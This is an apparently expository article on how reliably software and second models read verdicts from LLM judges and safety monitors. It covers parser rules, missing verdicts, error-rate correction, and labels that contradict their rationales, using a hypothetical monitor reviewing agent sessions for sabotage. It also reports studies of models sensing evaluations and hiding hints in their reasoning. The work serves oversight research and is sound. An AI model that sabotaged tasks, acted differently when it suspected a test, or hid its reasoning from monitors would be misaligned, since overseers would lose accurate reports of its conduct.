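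*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) takes the stricter approach. Its twelve judges compared pairs of answers in seven languages on five criteria, such as relevance and safety, and chose A, B or a tie for each. The parser accepts small departures from the format, including "Response A" for "A" and translated names for the criteria. It also accepts "A/B/Tie: B", where the judge copied the template and then chose. But it rejects "A/B/Tie" alone, conflicting answers and any output longer than 10,000 characters, and it never infers a verdict from the explanation.

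Small allowances for formatting errors can let a parser recover many more verdicts. When judges assessed all five criteria at once, 76.9% of outputs on average followed the format exactly, but the parser recovered 90.5% of the expected verdicts. When Phi-4-mini judged one criterion at a time, 8.1% of its outputs followed the format exactly, but the parser recovered 69.3% of the expected verdicts. A parser that required the exact format would have discarded most of that model's readable verdicts.

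Software should not guess at a hedged verdict. If the monitor left the verdict line off its note about the deleted log, the lenient approach would search the note for a familiar word, and the result would be as arbitrary as it was for the scripts that looked for "sabotage" or "benign". The strict approach would return "unparsed", which at least lets the company ask the monitor again or send the note to a person.

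### Extraction by a second model

A company can also give the text to another language model and ask it for the verdict. This model can handle bold type, negation and unfamiliar phrasing. Cichoń and Dmitruk compared this method with their parser on the same outputs, so any difference in the scores came from the extraction method.

Each test item was a pair of functions (short units of code): one with a security flaw and the same function after programmers had fixed it. A model got credit for a pair only if it called the flawed version vulnerable and the fixed version not vulnerable. Three open models served as extractors: Llama-3.3-70B, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B. They read each analysis and answered true or false to whether it concluded that the function contained an exploitable vulnerability. Their instructions were to judge only what the analysis concluded, not the code itself.

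For the median model, the extractors agreed with the verdict line on 99.9%, 96.8% and 99.9% of outputs that had one. Across all 68 models, using an extractor instead of the parser changed the share of pairs a model got right by a median of only 0.1 percentage points, so the cheaper parser was good enough for most models.

The exceptions were large, however, ranging from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 17. The gpt-oss-120b extractor sometimes read a "not vulnerable" verdict as "vulnerable", and it almost never made the opposite mistake. It lowered GPT-5.2's score from 11.1% to 6.4% (from 111 to 64 correct on 1,000 pairs) and GLM-4.7-Flash's from 13.2% to 5.7%. An extractor that agrees with 96.8% of verdict lines can still change scores this much because the models got so few pairs right in the first place.

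The biggest rise was for a modified version of gpt-oss-20b whose explanations often contradicted its verdict line. The parser scored the verdict line, while the extractors scored the explanation.

About 5,200 outputs, a little over 1% of the total, had no verdict line. Each extractor still labeled 44 to 57% of these "vulnerable" and 43 to 55% "not vulnerable", leaving at most 0.3% unanswered. Some of these labels recovered real verdicts. For example, VulnLLM-R-7B often output "Correct Answer: vulnerable", the format it had learned in training, and its score rose from 7% with the parser to 12% with an extractor.

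One model derived from DeepSeek-R1 left out the verdict line 19% of the time. It scored 10% with the parser and between 16% and 20% with an extractor, depending on the extractor. Even random answers to the missing cases could have raised the score, because tossing a coin for each function would get a quarter of the pairs right, a better result than 65 of the 68 models achieved. The higher scores therefore don't show that the extractors identified the model's verdicts correctly.

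In a separate check, Grok 4.3 answered "not vulnerable" for all 86 outputs that contained no text. An empty analysis does not conclude that a function is vulnerable, so "false" is a reasonable answer. As with the log note, the mistake is to record that answer as a finding of safety, because a monitor's empty output could then be counted as a verdict of "safe". The extractor needs a third option for texts that reach no conclusion, and ordinary code should check for empty text before passing anything to a model.

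Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend requiring a verdict line, parsing it with fixed rules, and reporting how often a second model disagrees with the result. This works well because the rules and the model make different errors. A high disagreement rate would have revealed both the bold type and the contradictory explanations, but someone would still have had to read examples to find out which method was wrong.

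### Mentioning something and relying on it

Two extractors can also disagree because they look for different things. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 reasoning traces, the text that models write while working towards an answer. These traces are not verdicts with a stated label, so the classifiers had to interpret them. The study is still relevant to monitors because companies use the same methods to count how often an agent's reasoning shows a particular behaviour.

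The traces come from an experiment in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), in which 12 models answered multiple-choice questions that contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a professor's suggestion. Young kept the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer and checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

The first classifier searched for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested", and found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of traces. The second began with the same search and gave the remaining traces to a panel of three language models, which brought the total to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged every trace itself and found an acknowledgement in 69.7%. (The first figure is doubtful. The paper's own breakdown by type of hint implies about 82% for the word search, though its breakdown by model does give 74.4%. The other two figures are consistent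 in both.)

By default, the word search counts a trace that matches no pattern as having hidden the hint. For one model, Nemotron-Nano-9B, the search found acknowledgements in 37.5% of traces, and the panel's review of the rest raised that to 67.4%. The panel could also miss acknowledgements, because it saw at most 4,000 characters of each trace.

Most of the disagreement between the panel method and Sonnet is about what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young gives the example of a model that notes a professor's suggestion of B, analyses the chemistry and reports that it "also" arrives at B. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement because the reasoning mentions the hint. Sonnet doesn't, because the reasoning attributes the answer to the chemistry rather than the hint. Young considers both readings defensible.

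| Type of hint | Panel method | Sonnet | Traces only the panel method counted | Traces only Sonnet counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's suggestion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 |
| The model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 |
| Unethical information | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 |

The two methods gave similar totals for grader hints, but they disagreed on 543 of those 2,829 traces. The totals were close because the disagreements mostly cancelled out, so comparing only the totals would make the methods look interchangeable.

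The choice of classifier also changed which models looked most open about the hint. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the panel method and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B went from ninth to third. Nobody labelled the traces by hand, so the study can't show which ranking is better. The result also depends on which text the software searches. In the original experiment, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only about 28.6% of their answers.

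Counts of how often models suspect a test have the same ambiguity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In ordinary English, a model that raises this possibility and dismisses it in the next sentence has still "considered" it, so the figure doesn't show that the model believed it was in a test or behaved differently because of it.

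Anthropic's own measure is much closer to reliance. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the definition, which counts a transcript only if the model treats the situation as a test and "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice". A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and awareness that isn't connected to anything the model does gets no more than 5. Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher.

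The stricter definition probably explains some of the gap between 96% and 43%, but the two figures also come from different tests and different evidence. Anthropic's judge used readings of the model's internal activity, which can show awareness that the model never puts into words. So subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give the share of cases in which the model noticed a test and ignored it.

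### Unparsed verdicts

When a parser returns "unparsed" instead of guessing a verdict, the company must decide what to do with those items. Dropping them biases the result if verdicts are more likely to be missing in some kinds of session than in others.

Suppose a monitor reviews 10,000 sessions, of which 200 involve sabotage, and that it is right every time. Sabotage takes longer to explain, so the monitor runs out of tokens before its verdict in 40% of the sabotage sessions and only 5% of the harmless ones. The parser then has no verdict for 80 sabotage sessions and 490 harmless ones, 570 in all. The true rate of sabotage is 2%, but the reported rate depends on what happens to those 570:

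| Treatment of unparsed sessions | Counted as sabotage | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 120 of 9,430 | 1.3% |
| Counted as safe | 120 of 10,000 | 1.2% |
| Counted as unsafe | 690 of 10,000 | 6.9% |

Dropping the 570 sessions with missing verdicts hides more than a third of the problem, even though the parser succeeded on 94% of sessions and the monitor made no mistakes. Unless the company knows why the verdicts are missing, it can say only that the rate is between 1.2% and 6.9%. Rerunning those sessions with a higher token limit would narrow that range far more than any statistical adjustment.

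A missing verdict is itself a warning sign that helps in deciding what to investigate. In this example, 14% of the unparsed sessions involve sabotage, well above the 1% threshold for a check. Checking all 570 would mean 490 needless checks with a loss of 1 each, or 490 in total. Treating them all as safe would miss 80 cases of sabotage with a loss of 99 each, or 7,920 in total.

In real tests, the verdicts that a parser can't read aren't a random sample. When Mikhailov and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers being compared, the share of readable verdicts from LLaMA-3.1-70B fell from 97.9% to 71.9%. Weak judges also produce more unreadable verdicts than strong ones, so dropping those verdicts can change a ranking. With unreadable verdicts counted as errors, Phi-4-mini was right 25.7% of the time and LLaMA-3.1-8B 27.8%. Dividing by the share of readable verdicts gives roughly 41%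 for Phi-4-mini and 37% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which reverses their order.

Whether to count missing verdicts as errors depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A company choosing a judge to use with a particular parser should count them, because it can't use a verdict it can't read. A researcher who wants to know how well a model assesses answers should report results with and without them. Laddha and colleagues use both rules in one study, counting an unreadable correct-or-incorrect verdict as wrong but dropping an item when they can't read a score from 1 to 5. The smallest judges produced most of the unreadable scores, so dropping those items makes these judges look better than counting the items as errors would.

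Missing verdicts don't always change the result much. On 90 pairs, raising GPT-5.2's output limit from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens increased its score by 2.2 points, which was within the margin of error. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect, but the cut-off outputs clearly didn't determine the model's score.

### Correcting the total for known errors

If a company knows how often its monitor and parser go wrong, it can correct the total they produce. It needs two figures. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that get the label "unsafe", and *specificity* is the share of harmless cases that get the label "safe". The share of sessions labelled unsafe is then

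labelled share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

The first part is the real cases that the monitor caught, and the second is the false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect. In their example, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. A model that answers correctly half the time would score 60% with this judge, and one that answers correctly 90% of the time would score 84%. The judge overstates the weaker model's accuracy and understates the stronger one's, which shrinks the gap between them from 40 points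 to 24.

Sensitivity and specificity figures must describe the monitor and the parser together. Suppose a monitor writes accusations against 90% of saboteurs and 5% of harmless agents. The parser records 10% of the accusations as "safe" and 2% of the "safe" verdicts as accusations. If the parser's errors don't depend on whether the monitor was right, the combined sensitivity is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.02, or 81.2%. The combined false-alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 6.4%, so specificity is 93.6%.

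If 2% of sessions involve sabotage, this system will label 7.9% as unsafe. Correcting with the combined figures brings the estimate back to 2%. But a team that measured the monitor by reading its notes, and forgot about the parser, would use 90% and 95% and get 3.4%. That estimate would be 70% too high, even though the team used the right formula and assessed the monitor correctly.

The correction works only if sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%. The parser at the start of this section labels everything safe, so its sensitivity is zero and its specificity is 100%. The formula then divides by zero and gives no estimate, which is correct because a label that never varies contains no information about the true rate. The calculation also has to include unparsed verdicts, which the company can count as either safe or unsafe as long as it uses the same rule when it measures the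 error rates.

Those rates have to come from cases that people have labelled, and small samples make the corrected estimate very uncertain. Suppose the company in the example measures sensitivity on 100 real cases and specificity on 1,000 harmless ones, then applies the correction to 10,000 new sessions. The 95% margin of error is about 2.1 percentage points either way, so an estimate of 2% is compatible with no sabotage. Nearly nine tenths of the variance comes from the harmless sample, because most sessions are harmless. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample of each kind first, then using the remaining effort to label whichever kind would narrow the margin most.

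Harmless cases are easy to neglect when testing a monitor. In one of its tests, AISI used a monitor to count a model's attempts to cheat. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, estimated how many attempts the monitor missed by running it on examples that people had found, and described its counts as lower bounds. The counts are lower bounds if the monitor misses more real attempts than it wrongly flags. But examples of cheating can reveal only the misses, and false alarms can outnumber them, as in the sabotage example, where the system labels about 790 sessions unsafe when only 200 are.

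According to Lee and colleagues, the correction stays unbiased under some differences between the labelled cases and the new ones that would bias other methods. The proportion of real cases can differ without biasing the correction, because each error rate describes only one kind of case. A difference in the cases themselves is more serious. If the company measures sensitivity on synthetic attacks that are easier to spot than real sabotage, it will overestimate how much the monitor catches, and the corrected rate will be too low. Changing the parser can also make the measured error rates wrong, so the company would need to measure both again even after a fix such as testing for INCORRECT first.

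The correction applies only to totals. The company can use it to estimate that about 200 of its 10,000 sessions involve sabotage, but not to identify which of the 790 sessions labelled unsafe are among them, or which cases of sabotage the parser labelled safe.

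## Verdicts that disagree with their own explanations

A parser can extract a monitor's verdict correctly and still miss an explanation that contradicts it. Suppose the note on the deleted log reads, "UNSAFE. The agent was clearing disk space, as its instructions allowed." Software that uses only the label halts the maintenance job, while a person who reads only the explanation closes the case. Both have interpreted their part of the note correctly. Cichoń and Dmitruk came across one model that often contradicted itself this way, and other researchers have measured how common the problem is.

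### Contradictions in code reviews

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short Python programs did what a written description required. The programs came from three standard collections with about 700 tasks, and each task had a correct program and a buggy one. In one prompt, they asked only for "yes" or "no". In another, they asked for a brief explanation after the verdict. In the longest, they asked for a verdict and then, if it was "no", an explanation and a corrected program.

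For the two prompts that asked for explanations, the researchers separated each verdict from its rationale and gave both to GPT-4o. They told it to ignore whether the code was correct and decide only whether the rationale supported the verdict. It could answer "consistent", "contradiction", or "unclear" if the rationale was too vague or mixed to justify the verdict. The percentages below are the paper's combined counts of contradictory and unclear outputs divided by the number of programs.

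| Model and programs | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all 1,434 | 24 (1.7%) | 39 (2.7%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, all 1,434 | 185 (12.9%) | 128 (8.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, largest collection (1,026) | 60 (5.8%) | 89 (8.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, smallest collection (80) | 4 (5.0%) | 16 (20.0%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1, smallest collection (80) | 2 (2.5%) | 18 (22.5%) |

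These rates are correct only if every output contained an explanation. The longest prompt asked for an explanation only after a "no" answer, so the rate among outputs with explanations could be higher.

The direction of the contradictions varied by model. In 93% of GPT-4o's 61 contradictions, the verdict was "no" but the explanation was favourable. In 88% of Gemini's 147, 73% of Llama's 98 and 72% of Mistral's 158, the verdict was "yes" but the explanation described a defect. Claude's were more evenly split.

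Gemini's pattern would be the more dangerous one in a monitor. If the label is "safe" but the explanation describes sabotage, the software files the case and probably nobody reads the explanation. When an "unsafe" label comes with a reassuring explanation, a reviewer will open the case and can resolve the contradiction.

### Critiques and rubric scores

Judges often give a verdict on each criterion in a list, and a verdict can conflict with the critique written to explain it. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two judges, the small Qwen2.5-3B and the larger gpt-oss-20b, on medical and scientific answers from two models, for eight combinations in all. A stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, then checked whether each critique supported its verdict, and failed critiques that were vague. A critique had to cover every part of the criterion to support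 "true", but only had to identify one unmet part to support "false".

In seven of the eight combinations, critiques matched verdicts more often when the judge wrote the verdict before the critique. Verdicts of "true" or "false" matched their critiques more often than scores from 0 to 10 did, again in seven of eight. When the judges marked all the criteria in a single response, the small judge's critiques matched its verdicts much less often, while results for the larger judge were mixed. A small monitor that checks a session for a dozen kinds of misconduct at once might have the same problem.

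An overall verdict can also conflict with a judge's own scores. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges compare pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict in the same response. The researchers fitted a formula that predicted the overall verdict from the five scores. The unexplained share is the fraction of the variance in overall verdicts that the formula does not account for (1 − *R*²). It is zero if the scores fully determine the verdict and 100% if they don't help predict it.

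| Judge | Unexplained share |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These figures probably overstate the problem, and they are not rates of contradiction. The instructions told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject. A judge that gave correctness more weight in mathematics and style more weight in fiction would be following them, but a formula with fixed weights would leave some of its verdicts unexplained. The software also silently recorded "no preference" when it couldn't extract a judgment, which adds noise. Even so, it would be hard to justify a DeepSeek verdict by pointing to the scores above it.

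The disagreement nearly disappeared when Feuer and colleagues turned the judgments into a ranking of models, where the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. A company that looked only at the ranking would have no reason to suspect that individual verdicts and scores disagreed.

### Consistent explanations for wrong verdicts

A rationale can agree with its verdict even when both are wrong. In *READER*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The model gives its reasons before the label, and it labelled 95.3% of the 9,600 test texts correctly. In every output the researchers evaluated, the rationale contained a statement supporting the label.

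The researchers also trained a simple classifier to guess the detector's label from the rationale alone. It succeeded for 99.97% of the detector's correct labels and 98.9% of its wrong ones. After they removed the words "AI" and "human" from the rationales, it still succeeded for 97.8% of the wrong ones. Checking for contradictions between label and rationale would therefore have caught almost none of the detector's mistakes.

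The same observation can support either label, human or AI. One of the test texts is a five-sentence story by a human writer about a man's holiday in Florida. The detector cited the story's very simple sentences as a sign of a human writer, and GPT-5.2 cited them as a sign of AI. Each explanation is consistent with its label, so that consistency can't show which label is right.

In the code reviews, too, looking for contradictions would have caught few errors. With the two prompts that asked for explanations, GPT-4o wrongly rejected correct programs nearly 1,100 times. It wrote "no" above a favourable explanation only about 57 times, so even if all 57 were errors, this check would have found only about 5% of the wrong rejections. Across all five models, 48% of the explanations for wrong rejections alleged a general error in the program's logic, often without a testable example. *Debate Helps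 Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes similar mistakes by judges that reject correct answers to puzzles. These judges typically derive a slightly wrong rule and then apply it, so the wrong verdict follows from their reasoning.

### Why verdicts and explanations conflict

A model writes its output in order and can't revise what it has already written. If it has to give its verdict first, it may write "no", then work through the program and find nothing wrong. GPT-4o's contradictions fit this account, but Jin and Chen always asked for the verdict first, so their results can't show that the order caused the contradictions. The results from Zhang and colleagues seem to conflict with the account, since critiques matched verdicts better when the verdict came first. Both findings make sense if models usually justify a verdict they have already written and contradict it only when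 they fail to find a justification.

There is good evidence that models can settle on an answer before composing their reasons for it. The 2026 paper *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* found that a probe could read a model's final answer from its internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered that activity to push the model towards a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented false premises that led to the answer and sometimes gave true premises that didn't. A consistency checker could detect the mismatch when true premises don't support the answer, but it would pass false premises that do.

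*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) ran a similar test on judges of summaries, changing labels that should have been irrelevant, and found that the judges often rationalised. It covered no other task and reported no confidence intervals. Written reasoning does affect verdicts, however. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), most judges became less consistent when they gave verdicts without explanations, though some of the strongest did not.

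Asking a model to explain its verdict can also change the verdict before the model has written any of the explanation. GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs in one collection when it had to answer only "yes" or "no", and 59% when it had to explain its answer afterwards. Since the explanation came after the verdict, the request for it, rather than its text, must have made the model stricter.

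Some conflicts arise because the label has too few options to express what the explanation does. A monitor that puts the chance that a deletion was sabotage at 10% might label it "UNSAFE" because it needs a check, then explain that it was probably routine. Both parts are right, since the label is about what to do and the explanation is about what probably happened, but a checker could call this a contradiction.

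If judges contradicted their explanations mainly because they had too few verdicts to choose from, a finer scale should help. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, scores from 0 to 10 matched their critiques less often than "true" or "false" did, which counts against that explanation. The evidence is indirect, because the checking model had different instructions for scores, and a scale leaves more room for small mismatches. A better test would give the same judge a third label, such as "unresolved", and check whether the contradictions disappear.

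### Models that check consistency

The rates of conflict depend on the models that measured them. GPT-4o checked its own code reviews as well as the other models', and Jin and Chen report no human check of its labels. It had the lowest rate of inconsistency across the full set of programs for which the paper gives complete counts, which could partly reflect leniency towards its own writing. A small rate of labelling errors can also distort low rates. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of consistent outputs, that would account for about 14 of the 24 inconsistencies it found in its own shorter reviews.

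Other tests suggest caution in using models to assess explanations. *C2-Faith* (2026) removed steps from chains of reasoning and found that judges overrated how complete the remaining text was. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026), models reached at most fair agreement with a lawyer about whether passages from a case supported the decision, in a sample of only 30 documents. Comparing a one-word verdict with its explanation is easier than either task, so these results don't show that the checkers of code reviews and critiques were often wrong.

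How well a checker judges an explanation also depends on the question it is asked. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) asked three judges to rate explanations of why a system had denied a request. When asked whether the reasons were true, the judges gave 84 to 89% of explanations a high rating and distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones barely better than chance. GPT-6 Luna separated good explanations from bad ones almost perfectly when the question was whether following the explanation would get the request approved, though the weakest judge did much worse. For a monitor's note, it may be better to ask "Would someone who read only this explanation open the backup?" than "Is this explanation sound?"

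### Which part to trust

None of these studies measured whether the verdict or the rationale is right more often when they conflict. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes two cases in which the rationale was better, because a judge marking students' mathematics identified the key error and still gave too high a score. There are also many correct verdicts with poor reasons. When the code reviewers correctly rejected a buggy program, they nearly always described the symptom correctly but identified the type of bug only 38 to 75% of the time, depending on the model and collection. (Some of these misses are debatable. In the paper's own example, the reviewer pointed out that a loop stopped at the wrong number, but described this as missing logic instead of a wrong value.)

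In a pilot for *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), Gemini flagged all 24 faulty answers when it saw only their citations, but gave the right reason for 11 of them. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) examined cases where AI judges and clinicians agreed that a chatbot's medical answer was complete, and found that their reasoning didn't overlap at all in 49.3% of them. A reviewer can therefore treat a correct alarm as a reason to investigate, but shouldn't limit the search to what the rationale mentions.

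When a verdict and its explanation conflict, the model's usual mistakes can help a reader decide which to trust. When GPT-4o gave a verdict with a brief explanation, about 41% of its "no" verdicts were wrong, compared with about 14% of Gemini's "yes" verdicts. A favourable explanation below a "no" from GPT-4o therefore deserves more weight than a complaint below a "yes" from Gemini. These figures come from tests in which half the programs had bugs, so a company would need to check a sample of conflicting outputs from its own monitor before relying on this comparison.

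Testing the claim, where possible, is better than choosing between two pieces of text. For the deleted log, that means opening the backup. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions and overturned the rejection if the fix changed nothing or made the program fail. On one collection of programs, this cut the average rate of wrong rejections from 54.8% to 16.3%. The method relied partly on tests that came with the programs, and a company that already had such tests would need a judge less.

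A conflict between a verdict and its explanation is also a reason to investigate, even though agreement proves little. If the masked-word results for the AI-text detector held across its full test set, the classifier would disagree with the label on about 10 of the roughly 450 wrong verdicts and 12 of the 9,150 correct ones. Nearly half of those 22 cases would be mistakes, compared with 5% of all verdicts, but reviewing them would still miss about 440 errors.

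Sending conflicting notes to review may add less work than their number suggests. At the rates for GPT-4o and Gemini with brief explanations, a monitor that reviewed 5,000 sessions a day would produce between about 85 and 645 conflicting or unclear notes. Those labelled "unsafe" would go to a reviewer anyway. The extra work comes from notes labelled "safe" whose explanations describe possible misconduct. With a 1% threshold for a check, the company should not close those cases on the label alone.

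## Comparative tests of verdict formats

A monitor that writes both a label and an explanation can contradict itself. A company could prevent this by asking for the label alone, but it would then lose the monitor's reasons. Every other format involves a similar trade-off. The table shows how a monitor that puts the chance of sabotage at 10% could report the deleted log in six formats.

| Format | Output for the deleted log | What it preserves | What it loses |
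|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | "No clear evidence of sabotage; the deleted log could be intentional, but this is likely benign" | The monitor's reasons and doubts | A fixed meaning that software can act on |
| Free text with a final verdict line | The same note, then "Verdict: SAFE" | The reasons, and a label that a parser can find | The 10% estimate |
| Binary label | SAFE | A decision | The reasons, and whether the decision was close |
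| Label with an "uncertain" option | UNCERTAIN | The fact that the monitor didn't settle the matter | Why it didn't, and how likely sabotage is |
| Numeric score | 10% | The likelihood, so the company can set its own threshold | The reasons, and how good the evidence is |
| Enforced fields with a rationale | Separate entries for likelihood, severity and so on | Each quantity, if the monitor fills in the fields well | Anything that has no field, unless the rationale covers it |

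None of the tests described here compared all six formats on the same cases. Most compared two or three, on tasks such as grading answers or checking facts.

### Readable verdicts

Enforced fields make it much easier for software to find a verdict. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of answers to 80 questions, ten times each, and gave an explanation followed by a verdict of "A", "B" or "tie". A parser found the verdict in only about 76% of Gemini's outputs, but in nearly all of Haiku's. In the main experiment, the system serving the models enforced two fields, an explanation and then a verdict with three allowed values. At least 99.8% of verdicts were then valid for each of four judges on each set of questions.

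The improvement is weak evidence about formats in general, because an unusual setting probably caused Gemini's failures. Ayyagari had given Gemini the smallest reasoning allowance it accepts, and it sometimes repeated itself until it reached the output limit, before writing a verdict. A normal allowance would probably have prevented most of this. It isn't clear why enforcement helped, since a model can also repeat itself inside an explanation field.

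A valid verdict can still change when the judge is run again. Ayyagari ran the main experiment ten times with identical inputs and settings meant to remove randomness. On one set of questions, Gemini's verdicts differed between any two runs on an average of 4.9% of comparisons. Among comparisons where its verdict changed at least once in the ten runs, that average was about 40%. A company that runs its monitor once and stores only the label can't tell which verdicts would have changed on a second run.

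Haiku's disagreement rate on that set was 0.13%, compared with 2.9% in the free-text pilot. The main experiment probably had more easy choices, because it compared ten models' answers with those of an old version of GPT-4, while the pilot compared answers from two related Gemini models. The drop is therefore probably not due to the enforced fields.

### Whether fixed formats harm reasoning

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether fixed formats make models reason worse. Parikh (2026) outlines the dispute in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*. Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that requiring structured output lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. Kurt replied the same year that the prompts and parsing were to blame, not the format. According to Parikh, papers from 2026 moved the argument to enforcement, in which software blocks any token that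 would break the format. They found that enforcement made outputs valid more often but correct less often, and suppressed behaviours such as calling tools.

Verdict formats are hard to compare partly because a fixed format can change several things at once. It may leave the model no room to reason before its verdict, it may change how the model responds to the request, and enforcing it may block words the model would otherwise have used.

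Judges seem to do worse without room to reason. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, most judges became less consistent when they gave no explanation, meaning they changed their preference more often when two answers swapped places. The loss was widespread on easier comparisons, where the answers came from six models of very different ability. On harder comparisons, where one model had written all the answers, Qwen3-30B became 52% less consistent, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved. Across the thirteen judges tested, the less consistent ones also made more errors on questions with known right answers, with a correlation of 0.89.

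This supports letting a monitor reason before it gives a verdict. A format with fixed fields can still allow this by putting an explanation field first, as Ayyagari's did.

Parikh tested how requesting a format affects answers by giving 44 models 31 short prompts with many equally good answers, such as "Name a tree". The models answered in either plain text or JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs. For the prompt "Pick a word", the most common answer ("serendipity") rose from 41% of answers in plain text to 64% in JSON, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

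Across all 31 prompts, Parikh measured how surprising each model's answer was, given the other 43 models' answers. The average fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, so a typical answer became about 16% more common among the other models. XML, another data format, had a similar effect. The YAML and CSV formats had no significant effect, and putting the answer in square brackets made answers slightly more varied.

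Enforcing JSON in software had almost no effect beyond that of asking for it in the prompt. On the 36 models that supported enforcement, the average was 1.79 bits in plain text, 1.56 when the prompt asked for JSON, and 1.53 when software also enforced it. This doesn't contradict the papers that found that enforcement reduced correctness, because Parikh's prompts had no wrong answers.

Parikh expects no harm from reduced variety where a task has one correct answer, as classification usually does. But a monitor's record may also contain fields with several defensible entries, such as the agent's likely motive, and the monitor might choose the most common one too often. Parikh also found 144 cases in which a model regularly gave an unusual answer in plain text, and asking for JSON significantly changed the answers in 76 of them. Error rates measured in a chat window may therefore not apply when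 a company deploys the monitor with JSON output.

The dispute remains unresolved for monitors. The best-supported claim is that a judge should have room to reason. None of these experiments compared the same judge on the same cases with and without enforced fields, so they don't establish whether those fields make verdicts less accurate when the judge has that room.

### Judges that avoid the "uncertain" label

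An "uncertain" option can help keep a monitor from forcing a doubtful case into "safe" or "unsafe", but only if the monitor uses it. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested four judges on AVeriTeC, a collection of factual claims that people have labelled supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. Each judge received a claim with evidence that annotators had already gathered, so a poor search couldn't cause it to miss one side.

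One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for a long time. The dataset's label was "conflicting", but a panel of three older models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%.

Xu's main prompt strongly encouraged judges to use the label "conflicting". It listed four situations that called for the label, told judges not to reduce a conflicting case to "refuted", and gave three worked examples. Another version only named the four labels and briefly explained each. In a third test, judges used the main prompt but first listed the evidence on each side. The first three columns show how often judges chose "supported" or "refuted" for the 150 claims labelled conflicting. The last column shows how often they called one-sided claims conflicting,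 without and with the evidence-listing step.

| Judge | Brief labels | Detailed instructions | Instructions and evidence list | One-sided claims called conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63% | 29% | 18% | 9% → 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64% | 30% | 22% | 5% → 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63% | 48% | 39% | 4% → 4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59% | 21% | 25% | 18% → 13% |

Clear instructions reduced every judge's error without making them label more one-sided claims as conflicting. Listing the evidence reduced the error further for three of the four judges, but much of GPT-5.6 Terra's improvement came from using "conflicting" more often. It labelled 17 more conflicting claims correctly but also mislabelled 11 more one-sided ones.

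Some judges could see the conflict and still chose a side. Xu asked them in a fresh session whether the evidence contained material support for both sides, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had chosen one, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. (The other two judges often failed to find a conflict even in cases they had themselves labelled conflicting, so Xu excluded their results.)

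Stated confidence would not have exposed these errors. The older panel's average confidence was 90% when it wrongly chose a side and 93% when it correctly chose one. Majority voting also hid some of the doubt, since in 13 of 27 such errors one of the three models had declined to choose a side and was outvoted. Labelling a claim conflicting whenever any model did so reduced the rate of these errors from 18.7% to 10%, but the panel's accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78% to 67%.

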